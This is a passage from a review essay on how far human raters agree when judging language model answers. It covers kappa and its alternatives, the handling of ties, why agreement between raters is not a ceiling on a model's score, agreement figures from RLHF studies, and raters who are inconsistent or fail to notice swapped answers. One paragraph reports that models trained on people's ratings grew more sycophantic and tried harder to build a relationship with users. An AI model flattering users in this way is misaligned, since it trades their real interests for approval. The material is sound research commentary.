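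The same two people judged whether 400 requests were natural and answerable. One rejected three requests and the other rejected six, with no overlap. Raw agreement was 97.75%, slightly below the 97.77% expected by chance, so κ was −0.010. The low κ is informative here because, although the two people agreed that most requests were fine, the data give no sign that they could agree on a bad one.

*Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* recommends reporting agreement separately for positive and negative verdicts. Negative agreement is twice the number of joint rejections, divided by the two people's combined rejections. For the 400 requests, positive agreement is 98.9%, but negative agreement is 0 out of 9.

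Some researchers use a measure that is less sensitive to imbalance. One is PABAK (prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa), which equals 2a − 1 when there are two verdicts. Another is Gwet's AC1, whose estimate of chance agreement, unlike κ's, shrinks as one verdict comes to dominate. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) reports both and leaves out κ because its test sets are unbalanced by design.

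These substitutes can give very different impressions of the same data. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, raters said yes to one question only 11.8% of the time. For that question, κ was 0.411 and AC1 was 0.846, which together imply raw agreement of about 88% and a PABAK of about 0.75. On Landis and Koch's scale, κ would be "moderate", AC1 "almost perfect" and PABAK "substantial". A high AC1 reflects agreement on the common verdict, so reporting it alone could hide the problem that Lu and colleagues found.

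With pairwise comparisons, the researcher's coding of the verdicts can alone create imbalance. In the four-answer example, suppose the researcher records whether the winning answer has the earlier letter in the alphabet, instead of which side of the screen it was on. Rater 1's verdict is then the same in all six comparisons. Although the raters' choices have not changed, Cohen's κ for raters 1 and 2 drops from 0.67 to 0, and Fleiss' κ for all three drops from 0.56 to −0.13.

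This happens in practice when researchers code the winner by model. If a new model beats an old one on 95% of prompts, κ will be low unless the raters also agree on which few prompts the old model won. Coding by screen side, with the sides randomised, measures whether raters pick the same answer. Both methods are reasonable, but a paper should state which one it used.

Readers can often detect the imbalance from the published figures. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports that a model judge with 85% agreement on MT-Bench, a set of questions with human verdicts, has a κ of about 0.48. It attributes the gap between the two figures to balanced verdicts, but balanced two-way verdicts would give a κ of 0.70. A κ of 0.48 requires chance agreement of about 71%, which means that the same verdict must make up at least 71% of the judge's choices and at least 71% of the humans' choices.

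κ can also reward raters for having different habits. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* traces this problem to Feinstein and Cicchetti. Suppose two raters agree on 60 pairs out of 100, and one of them picks the left answer 60 times. If the other picks left 70 times, chance agreement is 54% and κ is 0.13. If the other picks left only 30 times, chance agreement falls to 46% and κ doubles to 0.26.

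### When the disagreement is about ties

When raters are allowed to call a tie, much of their disagreement can be about whether one answer is better than the other. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro (2026) had six people judge the same 120 pairs of answers, and excluded one who agreed less with the rest. In 63% of the disagreements among the other five, one rater called a tie and another chose an answer. In the remaining 37%, the raters chose opposite answers.

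Two raters who prefer opposite responses disagree about quality, but when one marks a tie and the other a narrow preference, they may only differ in how readily they mark ties. Zhao and colleagues found that tie rates among their painting experts ranged from 0% to 25.7%, and that experts who used ties more tended to agree less with the group's consensus.

Researchers can treat a tie as a third verdict, drop every pair that either rater called a tie, or give partial credit when only one rater did. Casu and colleagues used all three methods. With ties as a third verdict, α was 0.47. On pairs where both raters preferred one response, the average κ was 0.68. For partial credit, they used a weighted κ in which a match scores 1, a tie against a decisive choice scores 1/2 and opposite choices score 0, with the same weights applied to chance agreement. Each rater's agreement with the other four averaged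 0.34 on this measure.

Partial credit surprisingly gives the lowest figure, probably again because of how the researchers coded the verdicts. For α, they recorded the name of the model whose answer won. The study used six models, so two verdicts drawn from the whole pool rarely match, and chance agreement is about 15%. But each pair contains only two models. With 23% ties and the remaining verdicts split evenly between the two, chance agreement on a given pair is about 35%.

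Based on the published figures, two raters who both picked a side agreed about 73% of the time, which gives a κ of about 0.46 when the two sides are the categories. The reported κ of 0.68 makes sense if it was also calculated with the names of six models as the categories.

How researchers treat undecided verdicts can reverse a comparison between tasks. *JudgeProfile* (2026) studied 19 model judges on about 50,000 pairs of answers. When it counted only cases that both judges had decided, the judges agreed more about specific attributes of the answers than about which answer was better overall. When it counted abstentions as a third category, agreement was higher for the overall preference (κ = 0.491) than for specific attributes (κ = 0.425). It is safest to report the tie rate, the agreement with ties included and the agreement on decided pairs.

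### Why agreement between raters is not a ceiling

It is arithmetically possible for a model to match human verdicts more often than people match one another. Researchers often assume it isn't, as *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* does when it calls the experts' 71.4% agreement a "practical upper bound" for any model trained on their labels.

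Suppose a share q of all possible raters prefers answer A, and the rest prefer B. Two raters picked at random agree if both choose A or both choose B:

P(two raters agree) = q² + (1 − q)²

A predictor that always names the more popular answer matches a random rater with probability max(q, 1 − q). Call this larger share m. The predictor's advantage is then:

m − (m² + (1 − m)²) = (1 − m)(2m − 1)

Since m is at least 1/2, neither factor can be negative, so the predictor never does worse than a second rater. The two do equally well only when raters are unanimous or evenly split. The predictor's advantage is largest, at 12.5 percentage points, when three-quarters of raters prefer the same answer. The predictor does better because it always picks the majority's answer, while a second rater sometimes prefers the other one.

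The predictor does better still if the test uses majority labels, which are less noisy than single verdicts. Here are the figures when 80% of raters prefer A:

| Comparison | Expected match |
|---|---|
| One rater with another | 68% |
| One rater with the majority of three others | 74% |
| Always naming A, compared with one rater | 80% |
| Always naming A, compared with the majority of three raters | 90% |

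Raw agreement limits how often a predictor can match a single rater. If raw agreement is a, the highest possible match rate lies between a and (1 + √(2a − 1))/2. The lower end applies if every item is either unanimous or evenly split, and the upper end applies if every item divides raters in the same proportion. For the research-report experts, the highest possible rate is between 71.4% and 82.7%. The model in that study reached 65.7%, which its developers describe as closing most of the gap, but it may have been as much as 17 percentage points below the highest possible rate.

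In *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) used simulations to challenge the assumption that a model can't score higher than the agreement between annotators. They point out that in 2017 Boguslav and Cohen had already found many real systems that exceeded this supposed limit, and that people kept repeating the claim.

*TASTE* (2026) provides better reference points, using five designers' votes on pairs of graphic designs. A single designer matched the majority of the other four 74.1% of the time. A predictor that was right whenever at least four designers agreed, and guessed on the three-to-two splits, would score 76.7%. The same votes imply that two designers agreed on only about 58% of pairs. A model that scored 65% would therefore look better than a human if compared with the 58% agreement between two designers, as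 is usual, but it would do worse than the typical designer's 74.1%.

*ReFigBench* (2026) tests how well models rebuild scientific figures as slides. A model judge matched 72.4% of people's decisive choices, while people matched each other 59.1% of the time. These figures are not directly comparable, because the judge's comes from 2,990 verdicts with ties removed and the human one comes from 154 pairs. Even on identical items, the judge could score higher simply because it had learned the majority's preferences.

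## How often do raters agree about model answers?

Two people who each pick the better of two model answers usually agree on 60% to 80% of pairs, compared with 50% if they chose at random. Researchers measure agreement in many ways, so the actual difference between a study that reports 67% and one that reports 71% may be much larger than four points.

### Results from 2019 to 2022

Ziegler and colleagues had people choose among four options, so guessing would have produced a match 25% of the time. This is partly why their results look like the worst of the early projects. The researchers' choices matched those of their hired raters only 38% of the time when the task was to find the happiest continuation of a story, and 46% of the time for summaries of Reddit posts. The researchers agreed with one another only about 60% of the time.

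After correction for chance agreement, these three figures become 0.17, 0.28 and 0.47. If there were only two possible verdicts and both were equally common, these values would correspond to raw agreement of 59%, 64% and 73%.

A year later, Stiennon and colleagues found that their raters agreed with one another on about 73% of pairs of summaries, and with the researchers about as often. The converted figure for agreement among Ziegler and colleagues themselves was also 73%. Hired raters' agreement had risen from the equivalent of 64% on Reddit summaries to 73%. The closer training and feedback in the second project probably helped, although the summaries had also changed.

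For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) reported 72.6% agreement among the raters who produced the training data and 77.3% among a separate group who had not. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues found that Anthropic's crowdworkers agreed with its researchers only about 63% of the time.

### Newer results

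In *HREF*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2024) collected four verdicts on each of 1,752 pairs of answers to prompts covering eleven kinds of task. Each pair contained an answer from one of 32 models and an answer from the same large Llama model. The raters were crowdworkers with university degrees, who spent about three minutes on each verdict and could call a tie. A rater matched the most common verdict of the other three 67.0% of the time.

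In *TaP*, Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025) had three PhD students judge 300 pairs of Chinese answers, also with ties allowed. Any two students agreed on 76.7% to 80.0% of the pairs. They give 60% to 75% as the usual range of agreement in earlier work.

*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* used 16 experts, each with at least a master's degree, to compare pairs of research reports. They had to read both reports in full, choose one and write down the main reason, and the instructions encouraged them to spend 10 to 15 minutes on each pair. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time. OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025), in which experienced professionals compared work from their own occupations, reports a similar figure, 71%.

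Some studies ask raters for judgments other than preference. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, built the UPHELD dataset from dialogues by professional scriptwriters. Five raters scored how similar each model's next line was to the writer's in content and style, and said whether the model's line was reasonable. Average κ was 0.33, and all five raters agreed on about a quarter of the data points.

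Omar and colleagues calculated Krippendorff's α for each of their 20 datasets. It was 0.28 for MultiPref, where raters say how strongly they prefer one answer over another, and 0.60 for SummEval, where they score summaries one at a time.

| Study or dataset | Who judged | Form of the verdict | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Researchers and hired raters | Best of four | 38% and 46% (60% among researchers) |
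| Stiennon and colleagues | Trained raters and researchers | Two summaries, 9-point scale | About 73% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Two groups of contractors | Ranking of four to nine answers, ties allowed | 72.6% and 77.3% |
| Bai and colleagues | Researchers and crowdworkers | Better of two answers | About 63% |
| Lyu and colleagues | Four crowdworkers per pair | Better of two answers, ties allowed | 67.0% with the most common verdict of the other three |
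| Jin and colleagues | Three PhD students | Better of two answers, ties allowed | 76.7% to 80.0% |
| *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* | Three experts per pair | Better of two reports, no ties | 71.4%, κ = 0.43 |
| Subasic and colleagues | Five raters per line of dialogue | Similarity scores and a yes-or-no question | κ = 0.33 |
| MultiPref | Two crowdworkers and two experts per pair | Strength of preference, five levels | α = 0.28 |
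| SummEval | Three raters per summary | Quality score, five levels | α = 0.60 |

### Why the figures are hard to compare

The crowdworkers' 67.0% and the report experts' 71.4% are not directly comparable. The crowdworkers' figure measures how often a rater matched the group's most common verdict, which is easier than matching one other person's verdict, as the experts' figure measures. If ties are ignored, two of Lyu and colleagues' raters probably agreed with each other on between 62% and 67% of pairs of answers, depending on how evenly the disagreement was spread. On Lyu and colleagues' measure, the report experts would score between 71% and 78%.

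Ties also make the comparison harder. The crowdworkers called a tie in 4.9% of their verdicts. If they did so independently, at least one of any two raters called a tie on nearly a tenth of the pairs of answers, and almost all of those cases count as disagreements. If raters had been required to pick an answer at random instead of calling a tie, about half of those cases would have been matches, and agreement between two raters would have been four or five percentage points higher.

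Quality control can also raise the published agreement rate. The research-report team reviewed any batch in which κ fell below 0.4, sent pairs that failed an audit to new experts, and discarded pairs that still had no majority after a fourth vote. The 71.4% therefore describes only the pairs that remained after these checks. Raters doing the same job without them would probably agree less.

The α values depend on the mix of items as well as on the raters. SummEval's raters scored one summary at a time, so every contrast between a terrible summary and a good one helped raise α. In a preference dataset, both answers in a pair may be good. The gap between 0.60 and 0.28 is therefore poor evidence that people judge summaries more reliably than they compare answers.

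Omar and colleagues used the same coefficient, α, throughout, so their results give a rough sense of scale. α was 0.88 for naming the object in a small photograph and 0.72 for guessing the star rating of a restaurant review. For preferences between generated images it was 0.12, which means that two people agree about 56% of the time if the two verdicts are equally common. It was 0.04 for generated videos and 0.01 for synthetic voices, barely better than chance. Raters agree more about text, with an α of 0.28 in MultiPref, than about generated images, videos or voices, but far less than they do on ordinary labelling tasks.

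Since so much varies between studies, the best evidence about what raises or lowers agreement comes from comparisons within a single study.

### Similar answers

Closeness in quality has the clearest effect on agreement: raters agree less often when the answers are similarly good. In Feng and colleagues' study, two people agreed on roughly six pairs in seven when the answers came from models of differing ability, but on two in three when they all came from the same model. When Stiennon and colleagues compared summaries themselves, they agreed with one another about 80% of the time on the easiest comparisons and about 65% on the hardest, which were between two summaries from the same model.

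Much of the high agreement among Jin and colleagues' students probably arose because they rarely had to choose between near-copies. The researchers had collected answers to each prompt from 65 models, the largest of which had several hundred times as many parameters as the smallest. They sorted the answers into five clusters by similarity and kept one from each. The research-report team instead wanted difficult comparisons, because training on easy ones improves a model little. It discarded reports with obvious errors and kept the best two for each question.

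Subasic and colleagues considered asking raters which of two lines was the more reasonable continuation of a dialogue. In a pilot, raters struggled to rank one reasonable line above another consistently, so the researchers asked whether a single line was reasonable instead. In the main study, raters agreed most about random lines and the writer's own line reworded by a model, two artificial cases where the right score was obvious.

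### Subject matter

The report experts agreed more on law and regulation (κ = 0.50) and science and technology (0.48) than on daily life (0.37) and the arts (0.35). If the verdicts were balanced, two experts agreed on about 75% of the legal pairs and 67% of the arts pairs. The same pool of experts followed the same instructions throughout, and with 5,651 pairs in all, a gap this large is probably not due to chance.

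It is tempting to conclude that people agree when a question has a right answer. Lyu and colleagues' results mostly fit that idea:

| Task | Agreement with the other three raters |
|---|---|
| Reasoning over numbers | 74.3% |
| Extracting facts from a text | 73.8% |
| Answering from a given text | 71.9% |
| Summarising | 63.4% |
| Brainstorming | 62.6% |
| Answering open questions | 59.5% |

The last row is the exception. One of the study's examples of an open question is whether tomatoes contain MSG, which has a right answer. A likely explanation is that most of the models got such questions right, so raters could rarely choose between two responses on correctness and judged length and manner instead. A rule that always chose the shorter answer matched the raters' verdicts on open questions 61.6% of the time, slightly more often than the raters matched one another.

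The study averaged about 40 prompts per task, so differences of two or three points between tasks mean little. The gap of nearly 15 points between numerical reasoning and open questions is less likely to be due to chance.

### Experts, crowdworkers and screening

In MultiPref, two crowdworkers and two experts judged each pair, but the α of 0.28 combines both groups, so it does not show whether experts agree with each other more than crowdworkers do. Comparisons across studies give no sign that expertise has a large effect. The report experts and the professionals in *GDPval* agreed about as often as the contractors who ranked InstructGPT's answers. Jin and colleagues' students agreed more than any of these groups, although the students' research interests were in computer science and the prompts came from 12 branches of the Chinese university curriculum.

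Expertise may matter more for whether a verdict is right than for whether raters agree. Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers can overlook factual errors, and those who miss the same error will still agree with one another. Adding a specialist who notices the error will lower the agreement but improve the data.

Ouyang and colleagues chose their main raters partly with a screening test, but these raters agreed with one another less often (72.6%) than a second group who did not take the test (77.3%). The two groups may have judged different material, so the difference does not show that screening lowers agreement.

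The effect of screening raters on agreement may depend on what the screening test measures. Lyu and colleagues gave 50 candidates ten pairs of answers each, with one answer in each pair clearly better. They required at least nine correct choices and hired 16 people. A test like this removes people who click carelessly, but it doesn't measure how the rest choose between two good answers.

The research-report team screened candidates with a test closer to the real task. Candidates judged 20 practice pairs and had to match the answers the researchers had agreed on after long discussion at least 80% of the time. Every later batch included more of these pairs, and the team paused and retrained anyone whose accuracy on them fell below 80%. This should raise agreement, because it selects people who share the researchers' standard and keeps them to it. For the same reason, the results are a weaker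 guide to what other readers would prefer.

### Discussion before voting

The highest agreement rate in this literature is about 95%, which Stiennon and colleagues reached among themselves on comparisons they had discussed. Without discussion, they agreed only about 80% of the time, even on the easiest comparisons.

Some of that increase is surely real improvement, as when one rater points out a false claim that the other missed. But raters also give way to a colleague who is senior or stubborn, and we can't tell from the 95% figure how much each contributes. Votes are no longer independent after a discussion, so a match between them is weaker evidence that a third person would choose the same answer. A fairer test would have two groups discuss the same pairs separately and then compare their conclusions.

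Discussion is most useful when researchers want a small set of carefully considered labels, such as the practice pairs for the report experts. If they want to know how users' opinions differ, discussion removes the differences they are trying to measure.

### Does agreement fall as models improve?

Raters will probably agree less often as models improve. People agree less when answers are close in quality, and the answers of leading models may become harder to tell apart as obvious mistakes disappear.

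The published figures do not show a decline in agreement between raters. Agreement was about 73% in Stiennon and colleagues' study in 2020, between 72.6% and 77.3% for InstructGPT in 2022, and 71.4% for the research reports in 2026. But this is weak evidence against a decline, because the tasks and raters changed each time. Researchers also choose which answers to pair, and a team that deliberately mixes strong and weak models, as Jin and colleagues did, can get high agreement in any year.

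Subasic and colleagues come nearest to a direct test, since their raters judged models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 under the same instructions. Apart from the two artificial cases, agreement was consistent across models. However, the raters always compared a model's line with a human writer's, so the study cannot show whether two GPT-5 answers are much harder to tell apart than two GPT-3.5 answers.

Better models also do not necessarily produce similar answers. Two accurate systems can still differ in the length and tone of their answers and in how much they ask the user before replying, and raters may or may not agree about those differences. So although there is fairly strong evidence that raters agree less when answers are close, a general decline in agreement over time remains a guess. To test for a decline, researchers would need the same raters to judge answers to the same prompts from several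 generations of models, always pairing models of the same generation.

### Is 71.4% the most a model could score?

The research-report team trained a model to write a list of weighted criteria for each question, and a second model used those criteria to score the two reports. Experts had preferred the higher-scoring report in 65.7% of the test pairs. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* compares this with its supposed upper bound of 71.4% and attributes most of the remaining error to ambiguous pairs.

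Besides the general problem with treating agreement as a ceiling, this comparison uses the wrong figure. The 71.4% is how often one expert matches another, but the test compared the model with the majority label of three experts. Each expert on the panel matches that label about 86% of the time, though this figure is inflated because the expert's own vote helped decide the label. A fourth expert would match it between 71% and 78% of the time, and a model that always picked the report most experts prefer would match it between 71% and 92% of the time. So 71.4% is the lowest the ceiling could be.

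The unanimous votes also cast doubt on the explanation that ambiguity causes most of the errors. If the experts were unanimous on 57.8% of the test pairs, as they were in the whole dataset, a model that got all of those right and guessed on the rest would score 79%. A model that scored 65.7% and did no better than guessing on the split votes would have been right on about 77% of the unanimous pairs, contradicting all three experts on nearly a quarter of them. If it did better than guessing on the split votes, it would have done even worse on the unanimous ones.

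Some unanimous votes are due to chance, since three people choosing at random between two reports will all pick the same one a quarter of the time. If experts either all agreed on a pair or were evenly split, chance would explain enough of the unanimous votes to make 71.4% the true limit. But some pairs probably fall between these extremes, and three votes per pair are too few to distinguish an even split from a 70% preference for one report. Ten or more votes on each of a few hundred pairs would give a much better estimate of how far the model could still improve.

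## Why do raters disagree with one another and with themselves?

A split vote doesn't show why the raters disagreed. Suppose four of five raters choose Answer B in the lease example and the fifth chooses A. The fifth rater may have looked up the statute, may dislike bulleted lists, may have taken "better" to mean "safer to act on", or may have clicked the wrong button. If the vote was a slip, more votes will outweigh it. If the instructions didn't make clear what "better" meant, the researcher has to rewrite them. If the fifth rater is the only one who checked the law, the majority label is wrong.

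### Length, layout and unclear prompts

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed count of the causes of disagreement. It uses the individual votes behind two datasets whose creators had published only the combined labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers, each judged by four raters. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and its three to five raters scored each answer from 1 to 5, so the researchers derived preferences from the scores. They called a pair "diverging" if raters disagreed about which answer was better, excluding pairs on which every vote was a tie or a slight preference. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs diverged, and in HelpSteer2, 24% did. Some raters strongly preferred one answer while others strongly preferred the other in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

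The researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset to draw up a list of ten causes. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset. A pair could have several causes, so the shares below overlap.

| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 356 words or 53 on whether gold or silver makes a better gift | 38% | 44% |
| Layout | A numbered list or headings for a comparison of two hot pots | 20% | 32% |
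| Unclear prompt | "Pretend you are a postgresql server": one answer describes the software, the other starts acting as it | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | Two bean recipes in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | Schrödinger's cat with more or less physics | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in the answers | A number-theory question answered with a method for listing primes | 14% | 24% |

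The other four causes involve refusals. Raters disagree about whether a model should have declined a request and, when both answers are refusals, about which is better.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste and unclear prompts, not simple noise. The table supports the first half of this conclusion better than the second. All ten causes it lists are features of the prompt or the answers, so the list excludes careless clicks. A researcher looking for a reason why two people might differ over a pair of texts will nearly always find one, and answers often differ in length even when raters agree about them. The three researchers also had trouble agreeing on the causes, with a κ for choosing exactly the same set of 0.59 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2.

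Many disagreements are also mild. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), two people comparing research ideas gave the same verdict 44% of the time and chose opposite sides only 10% of the time. In the remaining 46%, one called a tie and the other picked a side.

### Instructions with more than one defensible reading

Raters can also disagree because the question has more than one reasonable reading. Guerdan and colleagues distinguish two sources. An item is ambiguous if it lacks context, as when a rater can't tell whether a comment is a joke between friends. The task is vague if the instructions leave a word such as "toxic" or "helpful" partly undefined. In either case, a careful rater may find two verdicts equally reasonable and choose differently on different days.

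Forced choices hide cases where a rater finds both answers reasonable, just as they hide ties. If 60% of raters choose Answer A and 40% choose B, perhaps only 20% insist on A, while the other 80% find both reasonable and pick one at random, so nobody objects to A. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, under their model of how raters choose, researchers can work out which verdicts raters find acceptable only if they instruct raters on what to do when several seem reasonable. Researchers can add a "maybe" option and explain when to use it, or let raters tick every verdict they could defend.

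The final version of this work, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, also reports that using forced choices to pick a model judge led to a loss of up to 31% across 11 rating tasks.

### Do different groups of people want different answers?

Some disagreement between raters correlates with age, gender, education or ethnicity. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) examines DICES, a dataset of safety ratings that includes these details about the raters. The researchers trained a separate model on each group's majority vote, using models whose learned rules could be read, and compared the rules. Groups differed, for example, on whether a chatbot should refuse outright, gently redirect the user or give practical advice when the stakes are high. But many of the rules unique to one group applied to answers on which both groups agreed, so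 the groups reached the same verdict by different rules. The researchers do not claim that belonging to a group causes a person to rate in a certain way.

Knowing a rater's demographics and experience with AI seems to help little in predicting which answer they will prefer in ordinary conversations. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) reanalysed PRISM, a dataset from late 2023 in which people living in 35 countries wrote prompts and rated up to four answers to each on a 100-point scale. A model that ignored who the rater was predicted which of two answers a person rated higher 65.8% of the time. Adding demographic details and experience with AI lowered its accuracy by 0.55 percentage points. These details might still matter for a few contested topics, but an average over all conversations would hide that effect.

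Individuals differ more clearly than groups do. Chen and colleagues estimated how much each of the 1,396 participants rewarded longer answers. The average effect was 0.23 on their scale, and the standard deviation across people was 0.17. If people's tastes follow a bell curve, about one person in eleven prefers the shorter answer, all else being equal.

Identifying those people is harder. Participants had a median of six conversations each, and estimates of a person's tastes from one half of their conversations were almost unrelated to estimates from the other half (the average correlation was 0.02). The most useful personal information, participants' comments asking for changes such as shorter or longer answers, improved predictions by only 0.13 points.

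*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same question live by inviting 530 participants from the first study back two years later to talk with four unnamed models. One model had learned from each person's own earlier ratings, and another from everyone's pooled ratings. Participants preferred both to an untuned model, but the individual version was only marginally better than the pooled one. The individual model may have had too little to learn from, so this result doesn't establish that people mostly want the same thing. Chen and colleagues' simulations show that a handful of conversations would give poor estimates even if lasting differences of the size they found were real.

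### Errors that raters share

Small experiments, such as Hosking and colleagues' study of assertive answers, provided the early evidence that raters reward the wrong qualities. Larger, newer studies support this for length and layout. In Chen and colleagues' analysis, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rivals scored 5.6 points higher, with the prompt, the model and the other measured features held constant. The same increase in similarity to the prompt, a rough measure of relevance, added 3.7 points, and lists and headings added 1.9. When both answers came from the same model, the effect of length fell to 1.8 points.

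Length also affected what raters thought of the content. Of the 12 features Chen and colleagues measured, it had the strongest link with how factual and informative an answer seemed. The number of figures and names per hundred words had almost no link. The researchers didn't check whether the answers were correct, so they can't tell how often length misled raters. PRISM had also told the models to stay under 50 words, and among answers that short, a longer one may really be more complete.

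*Feedback Forensics* (2025) finds a similar pattern in MultiPref. Raters rewarded verbosity most (0.34), followed by structured formatting (0.23) and giving more examples (0.22). Agreeing with a user who was wrong had almost no link with winning (−0.01), perhaps because few pairs differed in that respect.

Raters in MultiPref favour longer answers on average, but length is also the most common cause that Zhang and colleagues found for their disagreements. Both can be true if most raters like more detail and a minority dislikes it, because long answers will then win most comparisons and still divide the raters. In that case, the majority label records only the majority's preference.

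A preference for length is a mistake only if the researcher wanted to measure something else. Rewarding unsupportive references is more clearly a mistake, because a reference that doesn't support the text is a fault by almost any standard. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that over three rounds of rating, evaluators took dense text and a large number of references as signs of quality, whether or not the references were credible or relevant. They also missed some factual errors amid the detail. They would probably have rated Answer B in the lease example highly, because it cites a real but irrelevant statute.

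A confident tone may cause raters to miss errors partly by discouraging them from checking. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) describes an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which people were more likely to verify an answer themselves if the model had used a phrase like "I'm not sure". But none of these newer studies repeats the experiment in which Hosking and colleagues varied the tone and counted the errors that raters missed, so there is still less evidence on confidence than on length.

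Kirk and colleagues found that models trained on people's ratings wrote longer, more sycophantic answers and tried harder to build a relationship with the user. People rewarded this in a short session, but Kirk and colleagues worry about its effects over a longer period. When a rater prefers an answer because they enjoy being agreed with, their vote accurately reflects their preference but is poor evidence that the answer was good for them.

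### Asking the same person twice

If raters disagreed only because their tastes differ, each rater would give the same verdict on a given pair of answers every time. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested this by having ten people judge pairs of answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. Only one answer in each pair drew on personal information about the user. Three days later, they judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

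| First verdict | Same answer preferred again | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 74% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 59% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68% |

These figures are rough. Even if the 75 judgements were independent, the true overall rate could lie anywhere between about 57% and 77%. The real uncertainty is larger because the judgements came from only ten people. The gap between strong and slight preferences is in the expected direction, but it could easily be due to chance. Not every change was a reversal, since a participant who first preferred one answer and later called the pair "about the same" also counted as having changed.

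Still, 68% is low, given that these people were judging answers to their own questions and the researchers had picked pairs with substantial differences. If every choice were equally uncertain, then by the earlier formula for agreement between two raters, a person who repeats a verdict 68% of the time would pick their usual answer 80% of the time. Two such people with the same tastes would also agree only 68% of the time, which is within the usual range for different raters. Inconsistency within each person could therefore account for much of the disagreement between people.

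Larger studies of repeated choices come from medical ethics. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Participants completed up to five sessions of 60 comparisons. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the patients and their details reordered each time. The analysis covers the 404 people who completed at least three sessions and passed every attention check. They departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the case, and did so more often when each patient had several points in their favour. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), a smaller study with ten sessions, found rates of 10% to 18% for controversial cases.

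The 68% figure for model answers also implies a departure rate of 20%, so the most unstable kidney cases may have been about as unstable as the judgements of model answers. The comparison is loose because the tasks have little in common. But the kidney studies show that attentive people change their minds about hard cases.

Some changes in a person's answers over time may be worth respecting rather than treating as error. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each participant's choices in each session and found that the models agreed less as the time between sessions grew. Random slips would make any two sessions differ by about the same amount, so the result suggests that some people gradually changed how they decided. Some came to rely on fewer facts about the patients, but the choices alone can't show whether they had worked out what mattered to them or were tired of the task.

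Raters are more consistent on some tasks than on others. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) had people rate how similar two answers were and later repeated some pairs in reversed order. It reports high consistency, and when both answers were identical, raters gave the top similarity score in 46 of 48 cases. Similarity is a narrower question than which answer is better, and gives raters less opportunity to weigh different qualities on different days.

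### Defending an answer one did not choose

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested raters using a method psychologists call choice blindness. In the original experiments, people chose between two faces, the experimenters secretly swapped the chosen face for the other, and people immediately objected to only 13% of the swaps.

Wu recruited 50 people online. Each read 20 short conversations from data that Bai and colleagues had collected at Anthropic, and chose the better of two answers for each conversation. After ten of these choices, Wu showed the person a new page with a single answer under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a reason. On four of these ten pages, the answer was the one the person had just rejected. The pages did not label the answer A or B or show the other answer.

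Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected (95% confidence interval 86% to 94%), and 39 of the 50 participants never objected. One person had chosen an answer explaining that Lucifer's title "morning star" refers to Venus. The page then showed the rejected answer instead, which called Lucifer itself a planet, and the person praised it for being specific and accurate.

Wu used language models to sort the written reasons by which answer they described, and then had the results checked by hand.

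| Content of the written reason | Swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An objection that this was the wrong answer | 18 | 9% |
| Details from the answer the person had chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Details from the swapped-in answer | 42 | 21% |
| General praise only | 71 | 35.5% |

The 91% overstates how often raters missed a swap, because Wu counted a swap as detected only if the rater objected to it in the reason they gave. In 69 cases, the reason described the answer the rater had originally chosen. These raters may have noticed the swap and taken it for a glitch, or written from memory without reading the page. Nine raters who had not objected during the task described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards. The clearest evidence of choice blindness is the 42 cases, about one in five, in which raters defended the rejected answer with details taken from it.

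The experiment is also limited evidence about the reliability of the labels, because the swap came after participants had chosen and the recorded labels were still the ones they had given. A person can choose carefully and moments later forget which of two short, unfamiliar texts they chose. Wu argues that it makes no difference whether people failed to notice the swap or noticed and kept quiet, since the training data would be equally wrong. But that is true only if something changes the labels after raters have given them, which does not normally happen. Testing whether the original choices were stable would require asking participants to choose again, which the paper lists as future work.

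Participants matched the labels already in the dataset only 56.1% of the time, which suggests that many pairs were close and that people had weak preferences to remember. Wu also cites experiments with faces in which accepting a swap changed people's later choices, so a rater who has defended a swapped answer might judge the next pairs differently.

The experiment is better evidence against relying on raters' written reasons. Projects often ask raters to explain their choices, partly as a check on quality, but a fluent explanation does not prove that the rater remembers the choice or knows what caused it. Chen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using a different method. People's stated reasons for choosing an answer closely followed how they had rated its qualities (a standardised association of 0.55), but barely followed the measured differences between the texts (about 0.03).

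### Are the labels preferences at all?

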